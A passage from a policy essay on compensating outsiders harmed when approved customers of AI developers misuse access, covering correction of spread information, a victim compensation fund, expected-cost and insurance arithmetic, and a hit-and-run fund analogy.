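Information often spreads beyond the customer. If the police passed a wrongly flagged phone number to another force, deleting their own entry won't stop that force from acting on it. The police should have to tell everyone who received the number that it was flagged by mistake. Deletion would have come too late for Krzysztof Brejza, because national television had already aired altered versions of his messages. He needed someone to publish evidence of what the originals contained.

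Some losses are easier to repair than to compensate with money. A patient who missed her scan when the appointment server crashed would probably gain more from an extra Saturday clinic, paid for by the testing firm, than from a $50 cheque.

### Who pays

OpenAI's indemnity moves the cost of a successful claim from OpenAI to its customer, but it doesn't help the dentist win one. A compensation fund could pay her directly. She would have to show that an approved customer's work affected her server and how much money she lost, but not that anyone was careless.

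Suppose a programme has 1,000 customer organisations, and each year 1% of them accidentally damage an outsider's system, at an average cost of $20,000. The expected cost is

$$1{,}000 \times 0.01 \times \$20{,}000 = \$200{,}000$$

a year, or $200 per organisation. That is very little for a security firm, so cost is not a good objection to paying claims of this size.

Rare disasters are harder to cover. If there is also a one in 50 chance each year that a test shuts down a hospital network and costs outsiders $20 million, the expected cost rises by $400,000 a year. But a fund that had collected $600,000 couldn't pay $20 million. The fund could handle claims up to, say, $100,000, and the programme could buy insurance for anything larger. The insurer would charge more than $400,000 a year for this risk, because it has its own costs and wants a profit.

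Insurance often excludes deliberate wrongdoing by the customer. If a private investigator used approved access to find a woman for her violent husband, the investigator's policy might pay her nothing. The fund should pay in such cases, because the developer vetted and approved the investigator, and then try to recover the money from him. It could pay a fixed sum to people whose psychiatric files were opened, since they may not be able to prove any financial loss.

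The right approach is less clear when nobody can identify the model. British motor insurers face a similar problem with hit-and-run drivers, and they jointly fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people injured by untraced drivers. AI developers could do the same for attacks that appear to involve AI. But many of those attackers will have used downloaded models whose makers pay nothing into the fund, and the developers that vet most carefully would be paying for harm done by other developers' customers. Investigators would also have to determine from the evidence left by an attack whether AI was involved, which they often can't. A fund should probably start with attacks traced to an approved customer. Most victims of AI-assisted crime would then get nothing, but a fund that promised to pay them all might never get financing.

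If the fund costs a developer little, the developer may treat the harm as a business expense. Charging customers more after each successful claim and publishing the number of claims and the amount paid would help. The fund should never require the dentist to keep quiet in return for compensation, because other people whom the same firm attacked may have no other way to find out about the attacks.
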